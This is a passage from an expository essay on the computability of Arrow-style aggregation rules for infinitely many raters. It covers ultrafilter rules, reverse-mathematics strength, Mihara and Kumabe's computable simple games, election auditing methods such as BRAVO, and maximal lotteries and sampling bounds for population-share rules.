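0′ isn't enough to apply a rule, but it is enough to specify one in a certain sense. An ultrafilter base is a sequence of coalitions, each contained in the previous one apart from finitely many members, that settles every dispute. This means that for every decidable coalition, some coalition in the sequence lies inside either it or its complement, again apart from finitely many members. The running coalitions in Mihara's construction settle disputes in this way.

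*Maximal Towers and Ultrafilter Bases in Computability Theory* (Lempp, Miller and colleagues, 2021) shows that an oracle can produce a base for the decidable coalitions exactly when it is "high", meaning that it can compute a function that eventually exceeds every function a program can compute. The 0′ oracle is high. To compute such a function at n, a program with 0′ finds out which of the first n programs stop on input n, runs those, and adds 1 to the largest output.

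A fast-growing function helps because it indicates how long to search before giving up. At each stage of the construction, a program has to choose an infinite part of the current coalition. It can't be sure which parts are infinite, but it can prefer the first one that keeps producing new members within the time the function allows. It makes only finitely many wrong choices for each coalition in the sequence, and these affect only finitely many members.

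Lempp and colleagues explain why no ordinary program can produce a base. Suppose a program could test membership in every coalition of the sequence. It could then divide the list of raters into consecutive blocks, considering one more coalition for each new block and making the block long enough to include a rater who belongs to all the coalitions considered so far. Let the raters in the odd-numbered blocks prefer x, and let everyone else prefer y. Every coalition in the sequence then has infinitely many members on both sides, so the sequence fails to settle a dispute that a program can describe.

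With 0′, an authority could therefore determine whether any rater u belongs to any coalition n of its base. The base would determine the winner in every describable electorate, but the authority couldn't always identify that winner. To do so, it would have to find a coalition in the sequence that has only finitely many members on one side, which is again a question about finiteness. It also couldn't always supply a membership test for coalition n, even though each coalition in the sequence has one. Lempp and colleagues prove that 0′ isn't enough to find these tests, and they note that 0″ is enough for several of their constructions.

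### Which axioms the theorems need

We can also measure how far these rules are from computable by asking which axioms are needed to prove that they exist. Eastaugh does this with reverse mathematics, a branch of logic that tries to prove axioms from theorems as well as theorems from axioms. The starting point is a weak system called RCA₀, which roughly corresponds to computable mathematics. It contains basic arithmetic and a limited form of induction, and it guarantees that a set of numbers exists only if a program can decide membership in it using sets already given.

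In this framework, a countable society has finitely many alternatives and numbered lists of raters, coalitions and profiles. A rule takes a profile's number as input. Eastaugh requires a way to find, for any profile and any pair of alternatives, the number of the coalition that ranks one at least as high as the other. He also requires enough profiles to prove that decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter. Both conditions are much weaker than Arrow's requirement that every profile be admissible.

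Eastaugh shows that RCA₀ proves Arrow's theorem. Everything in the theorem is finite, so it can be restated as a claim about all whole numbers that a program could check for each number separately. This means the theorem is also provable in primitive recursive arithmetic, a weaker system that philosophers often take to capture reasoning that never assumes a completed infinity. Eastaugh conjectures that an even weaker system would be enough.

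Fishburn's theorem needs a stronger axiom: for countable societies, Eastaugh proves that the theorem is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension over RCA₀. This axiom guarantees that a set exists for every property of numbers that can be defined by quantifying only over numbers, such as "this program stops at some step". Familiar theorems of analysis, including the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, have the same strength.

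To prove Fishburn's theorem from arithmetical comprehension, we sort the raters by which of the first n coalitions they belong to. This produces at most 2ⁿ groups, and at least one is infinite because there are infinitely many raters. As n grows, the groups form a branching tree. The axiom guarantees that the set of all infinite groups exists, so we can keep only those groups and follow a path through them. For each coalition, the path selects either that coalition or its complement, and the selected coalitions form a free ultrafilter.

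The other direction uses a society in which any non-dictatorial rule reveals information that no program can compute. Let h be a program that lists the codes of all programs that stop when run on their own code, in the order it finds them. For each number n, the society has a coalition of every rater v for which n is among the first v entries of that list. Each single rater also forms a coalition, and so does every set formed from these coalitions by taking complements, unions and intersections.

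If the list begins 5, 2, 9, the coalition for 2 contains everyone except raters 0 and 1. If 7 never appears, the coalition for 7 is empty. Suppose the members of the coalition for n prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. A non-dictatorial Arrow rule must then rank x above y if and only if n appears on the list. One program can write down the whole society, but any non-dictatorial rule for it could be used to solve the halting problem. Eastaugh points out that this improves on Mihara's result, because the society doesn't need to contain all the decidable coalitions.

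Eastaugh's equivalence requires much weaker assumptions than the one for unrestricted electorates, which involves free ultrafilters on every infinite set and therefore needs part of the axiom of choice. Numbered coalitions can be considered one at a time, so the axiom is unnecessary. But the equivalence still requires uncomputable sets to exist, and Eastaugh concludes that we can't in general hope for computable rules even in countable societies.

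Arithmetical comprehension doesn't separate 0′ from 0″, because applying it repeatedly gives both. Eastaugh calls the result about his society "easy", since it encodes only one jump, and asks for more precise information. We get some by replacing the coalitions based on h with those on the list from Andrews and colleagues. A single program can write down this new society too, but 0′ isn't enough to run any non-dictatorial rule for it. This too is derived from their lemma.

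### Electorates for which a program is enough

Eastaugh's simplest example of a society with a computable non-dictatorial rule allows only finite and cofinite coalitions. The input labels each coalition as finite or cofinite, and lists the members of a finite coalition or the raters left out of a cofinite one. A program can compute complements, unions and intersections from this input.

With three alternatives, the raters fall into at most 13 groups according to their rankings. Exactly one group counts as large, as under any ultrafilter rule. Here the large group is the cofinite one, and society adopts its ranking. For example, a profile might be described as "everyone ranks A, B, C except rater 3, who ranks B, A, C, and rater 17, who ranks C, B, A." The program reads this description and outputs A, B, C.

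This rule satisfies unanimity and independence, and it has no dictator because any single rater can be one of the exceptions. It also requires no arbitrary choices, because the cofinite coalitions form the only free ultrafilter for this society. Two teams told to "use a free ultrafilter" would therefore always announce the same result.

However, the society excludes every contested profile, meaning one in which infinitely many raters disagree with infinitely many others about some pair of alternatives. For any pair x and y, all but finitely many raters must agree, whether they prefer x, prefer y or are indifferent. So the even-numbered raters can't all disagree with the odd-numbered ones, and the three groups that produced a majority cycle can't form.

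The drug regulator could hardly use such a rule. If one expert prefers "prescription only" in every state of the world and another prefers unrestricted sale in every state, both sides contain infinitely many raters, so the profile isn't admissible. To be admissible, a profile would need all three experts to give the same ranking in all but finitely many states, and the rule would just return the ranking they already agreed on.

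A rule can still be computable without excluding all contested profiles. Suppose we also admit coalitions that follow a repeating pattern. We can describe each one by its period, the remainders it includes, and a finite list of exceptions, as in "even numbers, except 4 and 10". Complements, unions and intersections of these coalitions also have this form, and a program can compute their descriptions.

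For any pair of alternatives x and y, the program finds a common period for the three groups of raters who prefer x, prefer y or are indifferent. It then picks a multiple of that period larger than every exception and adopts the view of the rater with that number. Any such multiple gives the same answer. The winning coalitions form a free ultrafilter, and the rule satisfies unanimity and independence. Nobody is a dictator, because any rater can be listed as an exception.

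This rule ranks x above y if the even-numbered raters prefer x and the odd-numbered raters prefer y. When opinion depends on the remainder after dividing a rater's number by 3, society adopts the ranking of the raters with remainder 0. A designer could instead use remainder 1 for every period and get a different computable rule. The choice is still arbitrary, but a short instruction is now enough to specify it.

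The result isn't necessarily any fairer. In the drug regulator's numbering, expert j in state s is rater 3s + j, so the multiples of 3 are all expert 0 in different states. If each expert has the same ranking in every state, the program always adopts expert 0's ranking.

Both programs need input descriptions that state the long-run pattern. If the input were only a membership test, Mihara's impossibility proof would still apply, because the proof uses only finite and cofinite coalitions, and both societies admit all of them.

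## What an auditor can check from finitely many ballots

An audit here means a finite procedure that lets someone who distrusts a rule's operator confirm the announced result. The auditor might recount, recomputing the result from the same input. She might instead check a certificate, which is evidence from the operator that makes the result easier to check than to find. For example, an operator can certify that 8,051 is not prime by writing it as 83 × 97, and the auditor only has to multiply. A third method is to estimate the result from a sample of ballots and accept a small chance of error. None of these methods works in general for a rule built on a free ultrafilter, or for many simpler rules for infinitely many raters.

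### Files, certificates and samples

Suppose an operator runs an ultrafilter rule, announces that society prefers x to y, and gives an auditor a file of a million ballots, of which 990,000 favour x. The raters outside the file can settle the result either way, because any coalition that leaves out only finitely many raters is decisive. This would hold for a longer file too, even if every ballot in it favoured x or the auditor had chosen whose ballots to include.

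So a recount from ballots can't confirm the result, and no program can recount from every description of the whole electorate.

Certificates work for some descriptions, including those of the earlier electorates built from the two programs that repeatedly subtract 3 from 10. For the program that stops below 0, the operator can certify that x wins by stating that the program stops after four steps, which the auditor can check by running it. For the program that stops only at 0, the operator can certify that y wins with a short proof that the program never reaches 0, since every result is one more than a multiple of 3.

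However, no system of certificates can cover every case. Suppose every correct verdict had a certificate that a program could check, and no incorrect verdict had one. When nobody is indifferent, a program could try every finite text in turn, first as a certificate for x and then as one for y, until one passed. This search would always end with the correct verdict, so it would execute the rule, which no program can do.

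The auditor also has to know which ultrafilter the operator is using. Suppose the operator publishes in advance that the even-numbered raters are decisive and that the multiples of 3 are too. Then a proof that every multiple of 6 prefers x also proves that x wins. But if the multiples of 12 prefer x and everyone else prefers y, the multiples of 6 are divided, and the published coalitions don't determine the winner. The operator can announce either result and claim that her ultrafilter always contained the coalition she needed. The auditor can catch her if she contradicts an earlier announcement, but not if she chooses each new coalition to suit the result she wants. She can do this after publishing any finite number of coalitions, because infinitely many raters belong to all of them, and those raters can still split between x and y.

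Random sampling doesn't help. Suppose the auditor draws raters from some probability distribution, reads their ballots and then either confirms x or refuses. For any profile in which x is the correct result, we can choose N large enough that, with probability at least 99.9%, every rater she draws has a number below N. If the raters below N keep their ballots and everyone else prefers y, x is no longer the correct result, but she sees the same ballots unless she draws a rater numbered N or higher. Her chance of confirming x therefore falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a larger N makes the drop as small as we like.

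So if the auditor confirms wrong results at most 5% of the time, she also confirms correct results at most 5% of the time. She would do as well by ignoring the ballots and confirming the result at random 5% of the time.

A sample gives the auditor evidence only if she assumes something about the raters outside it, and even a strong assumption may not be enough. Suppose she knows that each rater independently prefers x with probability 2/3. By the earlier coin-toss argument, "x wins" has no probability when each rater is equally likely to prefer either alternative, and a similar argument works here. Suppose each rater rolls a die and joins one of three groups, for rolls of 1 or 2, 3 or 4, and 5 or 6. Exactly one of these groups is decisive, so exactly two of their three complements are decisive.

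Each complement is a coalition that every rater joins independently with probability 2/3. If such a coalition had a probability p of being decisive, the three probabilities would add up to 2, so p would be 2/3. But changing finitely many ballots never changes the verdict, so by the zero–one law p must be 0 or 1. The auditor therefore can't assign a probability to x winning, even though she knows how likely each rater is to support it.

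Other assumptions do let an auditor check the result from finitely many ballots. Suppose the electorate follows a repeating pattern with finitely many exceptions. One of the computable rules then adopts the view of any rater whose number is a multiple of the period and larger than that of every exception. If the auditor knows that the period is at most 6 and that no exception is above 1,000, she only needs to read the ballot of rater 1,020, because 1,020 is divisible by every number from 1 to 6. But no finite set of ballots can confirm that the pattern continues, so she has to assume it does.

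### Majority rule has the same problem

Arrow's theorem needs at least three alternatives. *Nonanonymity and sensitivity of computable simple games* (Mihara, 2004) studies rules for votes between two, x and y. Each rule is given by a simple game, which is a collection of winning coalitions. If the raters who prefer x form a winning coalition, x wins, and otherwise y wins. The raters are again 0, 1, 2 and so on, and only decidable coalitions can form. A game is computable if a program can tell from any membership test for a coalition whether that coalition wins.

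Mihara proved that a game is not computable if every cofinite coalition wins and the empty coalition loses. The halting construction needs only these two conditions, because the coalition it builds from a program is cofinite if the program halts and empty if it doesn't.

Mihara's theorem implies that no program can execute majority rule by long-run share, though Mihara doesn't discuss this rule. Under it, x wins if the share of the first n raters who prefer x settles at a value above one half as n grows, and y wins otherwise. If all but finitely many raters prefer x, the share settles at 1 and x wins. If nobody prefers x, the share is always 0 and y wins. The theorem therefore applies, even though the rule has no dictator and a vote between two alternatives can't produce a cycle. Knowing in advance that the vote won't be close doesn't help, since every electorate in the construction is either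 unanimous for y or has a long-run share of 100% for x.

Even the rule "x wins if at least one rater prefers it" is not computable, because all cofinite coalitions win and the empty one loses. A companion theorem by Mihara gives the same result for games in which the whole electorate wins but no finite coalition does. In *Computability of simple games*, Kumabe and Mihara (2007) apply a result of this kind to every rule under which x wins if fewer than some fixed number of raters oppose it, including unanimity, where that number is one.

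Under some of these rules, finitely many ballots can certify only one verdict. If x needs a single supporter, the operator can certify a win by naming one, but no finite set of ballots can show that x has no supporters. If x needs unanimity, she can certify a defeat by naming one dissenter, but she can't certify a win from finitely many ballots. Under majority rule by long-run share, finitely many ballots can't certify either verdict, because they don't affect the long-run share.

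### Rules that finitely many ballots can settle

Suppose x wins if everyone prefers it and loses if nobody does. Mihara showed that any computable game of this kind has a finite winning coalition and a losing coalition that contains all but finitely many raters.

A simple example is majority rule among raters 0, 1 and 2, with everyone else ignored. Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Computability of simple games*, a later paper with the same main title, describe it by listing the opening ballots that settle the vote:

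| Preferences of raters 0, 1 and, if needed, 2 | Winner |
|---|---|
| x, x | x |
| x, y, x | x |
| y, x, x | x |
| y, y | y |
| y, x, y | y |
| x, y, y | y |

The rule counts only the ballots of raters 0, 1 and 2, and the majority wins. If the even-numbered raters prefer x and the odd-numbered raters prefer y, those ballots are x, y, x, so x wins. Raters 0 and 1 form a finite winning coalition because they cast two of the three votes that count. All the other raters form a cofinite losing coalition because they cast only one.

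Kumabe and Mihara call a finite run of opening ballots "determining" if every electorate that begins with it has the same winner. Their 2007 paper proves that a game is computable exactly when programs can generate two lists of determining runs, one for x and one for y, such that every decidable coalition begins with a run on one of the lists. To find the winner, an official generates both lists until a run matches the ballots.

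For auditors, this theorem means that a complete description of the electorate gives no advantage over reading ballots. If a program can find the winner for every electorate in the domain by any analysis of its description, another program can do so by reading finitely many ballots in each case. Kumabe and Mihara state this equivalence.

A game can have both a finite winning coalition and a cofinite losing one without being computable. In an example from Kumabe and Mihara, rater 0's preference prevails unless every other rater disagrees with her. Raters 0 and 1 therefore form a winning coalition, and the remaining raters form a losing one. Suppose rater 0 prefers x to y. Once the auditor finds another rater who prefers x, she can confirm that x wins. If all the others prefer y, then y wins, but she can't establish this from finitely many ballots. The rule is therefore uncomputable, although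 it differs from a dictatorship only in this case.

Kumabe and Mihara construct a computable game in which no fixed, finite group of raters settles every vote. To find the winner, an official searches for programs that output 0 or 1 when run on their own codes. Each time she finds one, with code k, she reads rater k's ballot, counting a vote for x as 1 and a vote for y as 0. The first ballot that matches its program's output decides the winner.

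The search always ends because the coalition that prefers x is decidable. Some program, with code k, tests membership in that coalition. On input k, the program outputs 1 exactly if rater k prefers x, so its output matches rater k's ballot and the search stops at k or earlier. There is no upper limit on how many ballots the official may have to read. An earlier argument shows that there would have to be a limit if every combination of ballots could occur, but the search runs forever only on coalitions that no program can decide, and those are excluded here. This would be a poor way to hold an election, since the deciding rater depends on how the programs are numbered.

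Other sensible conditions are also compatible with computability. Kumabe and Mihara considered four: extra support never turns a win into a loss, a coalition and its complement never both win, they never both lose, and no rater has a veto. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives sixteen combinations. Five are impossible and one allows only dictatorships. For each of the other ten, they found both computable and uncomputable games that no finite committee settles.

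### What a checkable rule gives up

Kumabe and Mihara proved that a computable game can't treat all raters equally if the whole electorate wins and the empty coalition loses. Such a game violates even finite anonymity, which requires only that the result stay the same when finitely many raters exchange ballots. For example, under majority rule among raters 0, 1 and 2, raters 0 and 1 win by themselves, but raters 3 and 4 lose. Likewise, in every such game, some block of raters at the start of the list wins by itself, but a block of the same size loses if it comes late enough.

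Another form of anonymity gives every coalition a weight, with the whole electorate weighing 1, and requires coalitions of equal weight to either all win or all lose. If no single rater has any weight, a finite coalition weighs the same as the empty one. Since a computable game has a finite winning coalition, it violates this condition too. Mihara concludes that computable games violate "any conceivable notion of anonymity". This claim is slightly too strong, because a dictatorship satisfies the weight-based definition if the dictator has all the weight, though few people would call it anonymous.

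Mihara also defines a rule as insensitive if changing finitely many ballots never changes the result. Rules built on a single free ultrafilter are insensitive, and so is majority rule by long-run share. Insensitivity makes it impossible to audit a result from finitely many ballots, though many people would consider it a natural requirement for an infinite electorate. If x wins in one profile and y wins in another, changing both profiles to match the ballots an auditor has read affects neither result, so she can't tell from those ballots whether x or y won.

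Conversely, if an auditor can check a rule by reading finitely many ballots, some finite group can decide the outcome. When everyone prefers x to y, the auditor can confirm that x wins by reading the ballots of some finite group. Her conclusion must be correct whatever the other raters prefer, so this group can impose x whenever all its members prefer it. In the same way, some finite group can impose y. The two groups must share at least one member, because otherwise they could impose opposite results in the same vote.

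With two alternatives, several raters can share this power, as the committee of three does. With more alternatives, cycles can rule out even an alternative that no winning coalition would replace with another. Kumabe and Mihara extend a 1979 theorem by Nakamura that shows when such an alternative always exists. The number of alternatives must be finite and smaller than the game's Nakamura number. If no rater has a veto, this is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member in common.

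A committee of three that decides by majority has a Nakamura number of three, because the three possible pairs have no common member. It therefore always avoids cycles with two alternatives, but with three it can produce Condorcet's cycle. A committee of eleven that requires ten votes has a Nakamura number of eleven, so it avoids cycles with up to ten alternatives. However, any two members can block a change.

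If no rater has a veto, the Nakamura number is at most one more than the size of the smallest winning coalition. A computable game without a veto therefore always has a limit on the number of alternatives among which it can guarantee an unbeaten choice. If ten raters can impose a result in such a game, it can't guarantee an unbeaten choice among eleven alternatives. Some uncomputable games have no such limit. For example, if x beats y whenever fewer than two raters disagree, any finite list of alternatives has an unbeaten member.

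### Auditing a finite election

In a finite election, the auditor can count every ballot. A risk-limiting audit examines a random sample of ballots and stops short of a full count if the sample gives strong enough evidence for the reported winner. The lecture notes *Auditing Elections* define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. An outcome is wrong if a full manual tally of the paper ballots would show a different winner. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome leads at least 95% of the time to a full tally, whose result replaces the reported one.

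BRAVO, a method that Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012, keeps a running score. Suppose there are two candidates and the reported winner has 60% of the votes. The score starts at 1. Each sampled ballot for the reported winner multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. With a 5% risk limit, the auditor confirms the result when the score exceeds 1/0.05 = 20. If the first 100 ballots split 60 to 40, the score is about 7.5, so she keeps sampling. If the first 150 split 90 to 60, the score is about 20.5 and she can stop.

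Suppose the election was actually a tie. Each ballot then multiplies the score by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. These factors average 1, so the expected score stays at 1 however many ballots the auditor draws. Because the score is never negative, if it had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, the expected score would exceed 1. The auditor therefore confirms the reported winner with probability at most 5%, and with a lower probability if the other candidate won. Unlike the guarantee for the repeating-pattern electorates, this one requires no assumption about how the unread ballots split.

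When there are more than two candidates, BRAVO tests each reported winner against each reported loser. *RAIRE* (2019) gives an example with three such pairs and a 5% risk limit. If the reported counts are accurate, the auditor expects to need 44.5 ballots for one pair, 246 for another and 6,885 for the third. She uses the same sample for all three tests, so she expects to draw 6,885 ballots in total.

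Samples can be small compared with the electorate. According to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), sampling 1% of ballots would have been enough to confirm the 2016 US presidential result in the vast majority of states, if the reported results were correct. The sample size needed also depends heavily on the audit method. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, whereas Stark (2023) estimates that his ONEAudit method would have needed about 1,300.

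*Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) lists what BRAVO needs besides the ballots, including a manifest that tells the auditor where to find each ballot and an upper bound N on the number of ballots. The auditor draws random numbers from 1 to N and retrieves the corresponding ballots. An infinite electorate has no such N, and the auditor cannot give every rater the same chance of selection.

An auditor with infinitely many ballots cannot fall back on a full count. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) points out that an audit that always demands a hand count satisfies the definition for every risk limit, because it never confirms a wrong result. Sampling reduces the work, but an audit can guarantee that it will correct most wrong outcomes only if all the ballots can be counted when the sample is unconvincing.

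## Rules based on population shares and random samples

The usual way to handle an unlimited population is to treat it as a probability distribution over rankings. There are six ways to rank three alternatives without ties, so the population is reduced to six shares that add up to 1. A population-share rule uses only these shares and ignores who holds which ranking. If the shares are fractions such as 45/100, a program can read them and compute the result, however many raters there are.

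Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, point out that this description guarantees that all raters count equally and that copying every rater the same number of times doesn't change the result.

Arrow's theorem also applies to rules based on population shares. Suppose the population consists of three blocks of one third each, and everyone in a block has the same ranking. If a rule always returns a ranking and satisfies unanimity and independence, Arrow's theorem for three raters makes one block a dictator. The rule then ranks x above y when only that block prefers x. But the shares are the same when only another block prefers x, so the rule must rank x above y in that case too, even though the dictator prefers y. This is a contradiction, so no rule based on population shares can meet all three conditions.

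### What each rule gives up

Pairwise majority satisfies unanimity, independence and equal treatment, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. If a third of the population ranks A, B, C, a third ranks B, C, A and a third ranks C, A, B, it produces the earlier cycle, with two-thirds preferring A to B, two-thirds preferring B to C and two-thirds preferring C to A.

The Borda count always produces a ranking. In a population, an alternative's Borda score is, up to a constant factor, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind to analyse the training of AI systems. The three alternatives tie in the cycle above, but an uneven cycle separates them. Suppose 45% of raters rank the alternatives A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A and 20% rank them C, A,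 B. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the average scores are 1.10 for A, 1.15 for B and 0.75 for C, so B comes first. If everyone then moves C to the bottom of their ranking, A overtakes B by 1.65 to 1.35, which again violates independence.

A maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability instead of a rank. Let M(x, y) be the share of raters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery that selects each alternative x with probability p(x) is maximal if, for every alternative y, the sum of p(x) × M(x, y) over all x is at least 0. This means that if we draw an alternative from the lottery and a rater at random from the population, the rater is at least as likely to prefer the drawn alternative to y as the reverse.

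In the cycle with equal thirds, M(A, B), M(B, C) and M(C, A) are all 1/3. The condition requires p(C) ≥ p(B) for y = A, p(A) ≥ p(C) for y = B, and p(B) ≥ p(A) for y = C. All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the lottery gives each alternative a probability of 1/3.

In the uneven cycle, the margins are 0.30 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.10 for C over A. The same three conditions give A 60%, B 10% and C 30%. Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The table compares the rules on this population, including random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random and selects her first choice.

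| Rule | Result for the 45/35/20 population | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | A ranking for every profile |
| Borda count | B, then A, then C | Independence |
| Maximal lottery | A 60%, C 30%, B 10% | A ranking, and a certain winner when majorities cycle |
| Random dictatorship | A 45%, B 35%, C 20% | A ranking, and a certain winner unless all raters have the same first choice |

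The maximal lottery gives the Borda winner, B, the smallest chance of being selected, so the choice of rule matters even when everyone agrees on the shares.

A maximal lottery always exists. This can be shown with a game in which two players each name an alternative, and the one whose alternative a majority prefers to the other's wins the margin from her opponent. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a random strategy that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does, and these strategies are exactly the maximal lotteries. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), which proposes the rule for training language models, notes that linear programming can compute one efficiently. When the number of raters is odd and no ranking contains ties, there is only one maximal lottery.

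Maximal lotteries don't satisfy Arrow's independence condition in its original form. If only A and B were available, A would win for certain, because 65% prefer it to B. Adding C gives B a 10% chance of winning. Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim only that maximal lotteries satisfy independence "in a probabilistic sense".

The maximal lottery rule does protect against duplicates, which can distort the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters prefer x to y and the rest prefer y to x. Someone then adds y′, a near-copy that every rater places just below y. The average Borda scores are 1.2 for x, 1.4 for y and 0.4 for y′, so adding the copy makes y the winner. The maximal lottery still selects x with certainty, because a majority prefers x to each of the others.

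Brandl and Brandt (2026) show in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that maximal lotteries are the only rule for choosing lotteries that meets two consistency conditions. If two electorates would both accept a lottery, the combined electorate must accept it too. If several alternatives are variants of one another, the rule must treat them as one alternative and divide its probability among them as it would if only the variants were available. The proof also assumes weaker conditions, for example that adding a single rater can always break a tie. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig had proved the result for population shares, and the 2026 paper extends it to finite numbers of raters. No rule that selects alternatives without probabilities can meet both consistency conditions.

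Brandl and colleagues concede that a lottery would be highly controversial for a US presidential election, though a group of coworkers might use one to choose where to have lunch. They also argue that the rule randomises only when there is reason to. The winner is certain exactly when a majority prefers one alternative to each of the others, and they cite a summary of 37 empirical studies that found that majority cycles are probably not widespread. Cycles become more likely as the number of alternatives grows. In one simulation with 15 raters, the probability that such a winner exists fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with fifty.

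### When a numbered list has no shares

All these rules assume that the shares exist. For raters 1, 2, 3 and so on, the natural definition is the long-run share, or limiting density, but some coalitions have none. For example, if the raters form consecutive blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the blocks alternate between preferring x and preferring y, starting with x, then the raters who prefer x have no long-run share.

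| Raters counted | Raters who prefer x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 71.4% |
| 15 | 5 | 33.3% |
| 31 | 21 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 21 | 33.3% |

Each block is longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so the lead changes in every block. The share keeps moving between one third and about two thirds, so counting more raters never determines which option is ahead.

Even when a limit exists, it depends on the order of the list. If even-numbered raters prefer x and odd-numbered raters prefer y, the limit of x's share is one half. If we list two even-numbered raters for every odd-numbered one, as in 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3, 10, 12, 5, and so on, the limit becomes two-thirds, although the list contains the same raters with the same preferences. As long as infinitely many raters are on each side, we can reorder the list to make the limit any number from 0 to 1, or to make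 it not exist.

This is why Fey needed a weaker form of anonymity to extend majority rule to infinite populations. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, with finitely many raters and two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that treats raters equally, treats alternatives equally, and lets a single change of mind break a tie. If the result had to stay the same after every reordering of an infinite population, any vote with infinitely many raters on each side would be a tie, even if only one rater in a million supported x. If the result had to stay the same only when finitely many raters exchanged places, ultrafilter rules would still qualify. Fey's bounded anonymity allows a reordering only if, among the first n raters, the share who move beyond position n approaches zero as n grows. This condition permits exchanges between neighbours and excludes the reordering that turned one half into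 two-thirds.

Fey also replaces May's condition on ties, since one rater in an infinite list has no weight. Under the new condition, a tie must break only when a positive share of the list changes sides. With these changes, the conditions determine the result for every coalition that has a limiting density. An alternative wins if its share is above one half and ties if it is exactly one half. Ties are typical in the sense that if every rater votes by tossing a fair coin, the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, and the rule declares a tie.

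The conditions don't settle votes like the one with doubling blocks. Limiting density can be extended to every coalition, but Fey notes that the usual method uses a free ultrafilter, and so depends on the axiom of choice. The ultrafilter determines which list lengths count, and a coalition's share is the value it approaches along those lengths. Different ultrafilters can give different shares. In the doubling-blocks example, one gives x a third of the raters and another gives it two-thirds. Even for lists where every share has a limit, no program can find the majority winner from a description of the list, as explained in the discussion of audits.

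Weighting the raters by a probability distribution avoids the dependence on order. In the drug regulator example, the three experts can have equal weight and each state can count in proportion to its probability. Every coalition then has a definite share, and a policy that all three experts prefer in the most likely states wins under majority rule. But the regulator has to estimate each state's probability, which Mihara's arrangement was meant to avoid.

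### Estimating a share from a sample

If we can draw raters at random from the distribution, we don't need to know the shares in advance. To estimate the share that prefers x to y, we choose a sample size n, draw n raters independently, ask each for her preference, and compute the share in the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this estimate differs from the true share by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²), where exp(z) is e to the power z. This bound is at most 5% when n is at least ln(40)/(2ε²).

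| Largest error allowed | Independent draws needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,612 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so the same 4,612 draws are enough for a city or an infinite population. The formula also holds however opinion is divided.

Suppose 2,421 of 4,612 sampled raters prefer x, or 52.5%. The margin of error puts the true share between 50.5% and 54.5%, so we can announce that x leads. If 2,350 prefer x, or about 51%, the range includes 50% and we can't name a winner yet.

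We can use one sample for several pairs, because each rater can supply a full ranking. To be 95% confident that the sample shares for all three pairs among three alternatives are within 0.02 of the population shares, we need 5,985 draws. For all 45 pairs among ten alternatives, we need 9,370.

Greater precision increases the required sample far more than extra alternatives do. Halving the allowed error quadruples the sample, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. When opinion is nearly even, the share in a sample of 10,000 typically differs from the true share by about half a percentage point. A lead of that size is hard to distinguish from chance, and detecting a lead one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many ballots.

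Some lotteries need no estimate. One random ballot is enough to execute random dictatorship exactly, since the chance that it ranks A first is A's share of first places. For maximal lotteries, *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes a method using an urn of balls, each labelled with an alternative. In each round, a randomly selected rater draws two balls and chooses between their labels, without having to give a full ranking. A ball with the winning label then replaces the other one. Occasionally, a ball with a random label replaces a random ball instead. If the urn is large and these random replacements are rare, the long-run frequencies of the winners come close to a maximal lottery.

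### Why a sample can't confirm an exact tie

Suppose a sampling procedure announces a tie at least 95% of the time when the population is exactly tied. Then for some N, it announces a tie within the first N ballots at least 94% of the time. Now let a fraction 0.01/N of the population switch from y to x. The chance that any of the first N ballots comes from someone who switched is at most 1%. The procedure therefore still announces a tie at least 93% of the time, although x is now ahead.

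An official could instead keep enlarging the sample until one side has a clear lead. Each check adds some risk of error, so she might allow a 2.5% risk at the first check, 1.25% at the second, and so on, for a total of at most 5%. If she also tightens the margin of error each time, she will eventually find the leader whenever there is one. But if the population is exactly tied, she has at least a 95% chance of never stopping.

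The difficulty remains without random sampling, even if a program can compute x's share to any number of decimal places. Take any program e, and let the share be 1/2 + 1/2ˢ if e stops after s steps, and exactly 1/2 if e never stops. To find the share to within 1/2ᵏ, we run e for k steps. If e stops in that time, we know the share exactly, and otherwise 1/2 is close enough. But an algorithm that could always tell whether the share was exactly 1/2 would solve the halting problem.

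Calling every result between 49% and 51% a tie doesn't help, because a share of exactly 51% then causes the same problem. Officials can fix the sample size in advance and use the sample's result. This always produces an answer, but in a close contest another sample could easily give a different one. Random dictatorship avoids the problem because a tiny change in the shares changes the probabilities only slightly, so it never has to determine whether a share is above or below a threshold. Its drawback is that an alternative that 10% of raters rank first wins 10% of the time.

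### Whether Arrow's problem fades in a large electorate

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a rule fails on some profile. If 100 raters each choose one of the six rankings at random, any particular profile has a probability of 1 in 6¹⁰⁰, where 6¹⁰⁰ has 78 digits. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a rule for many raters could avoid cycles almost all the time. Mossel (2009) proves in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* that it can do so only if it is close to one of a few unattractive rules.

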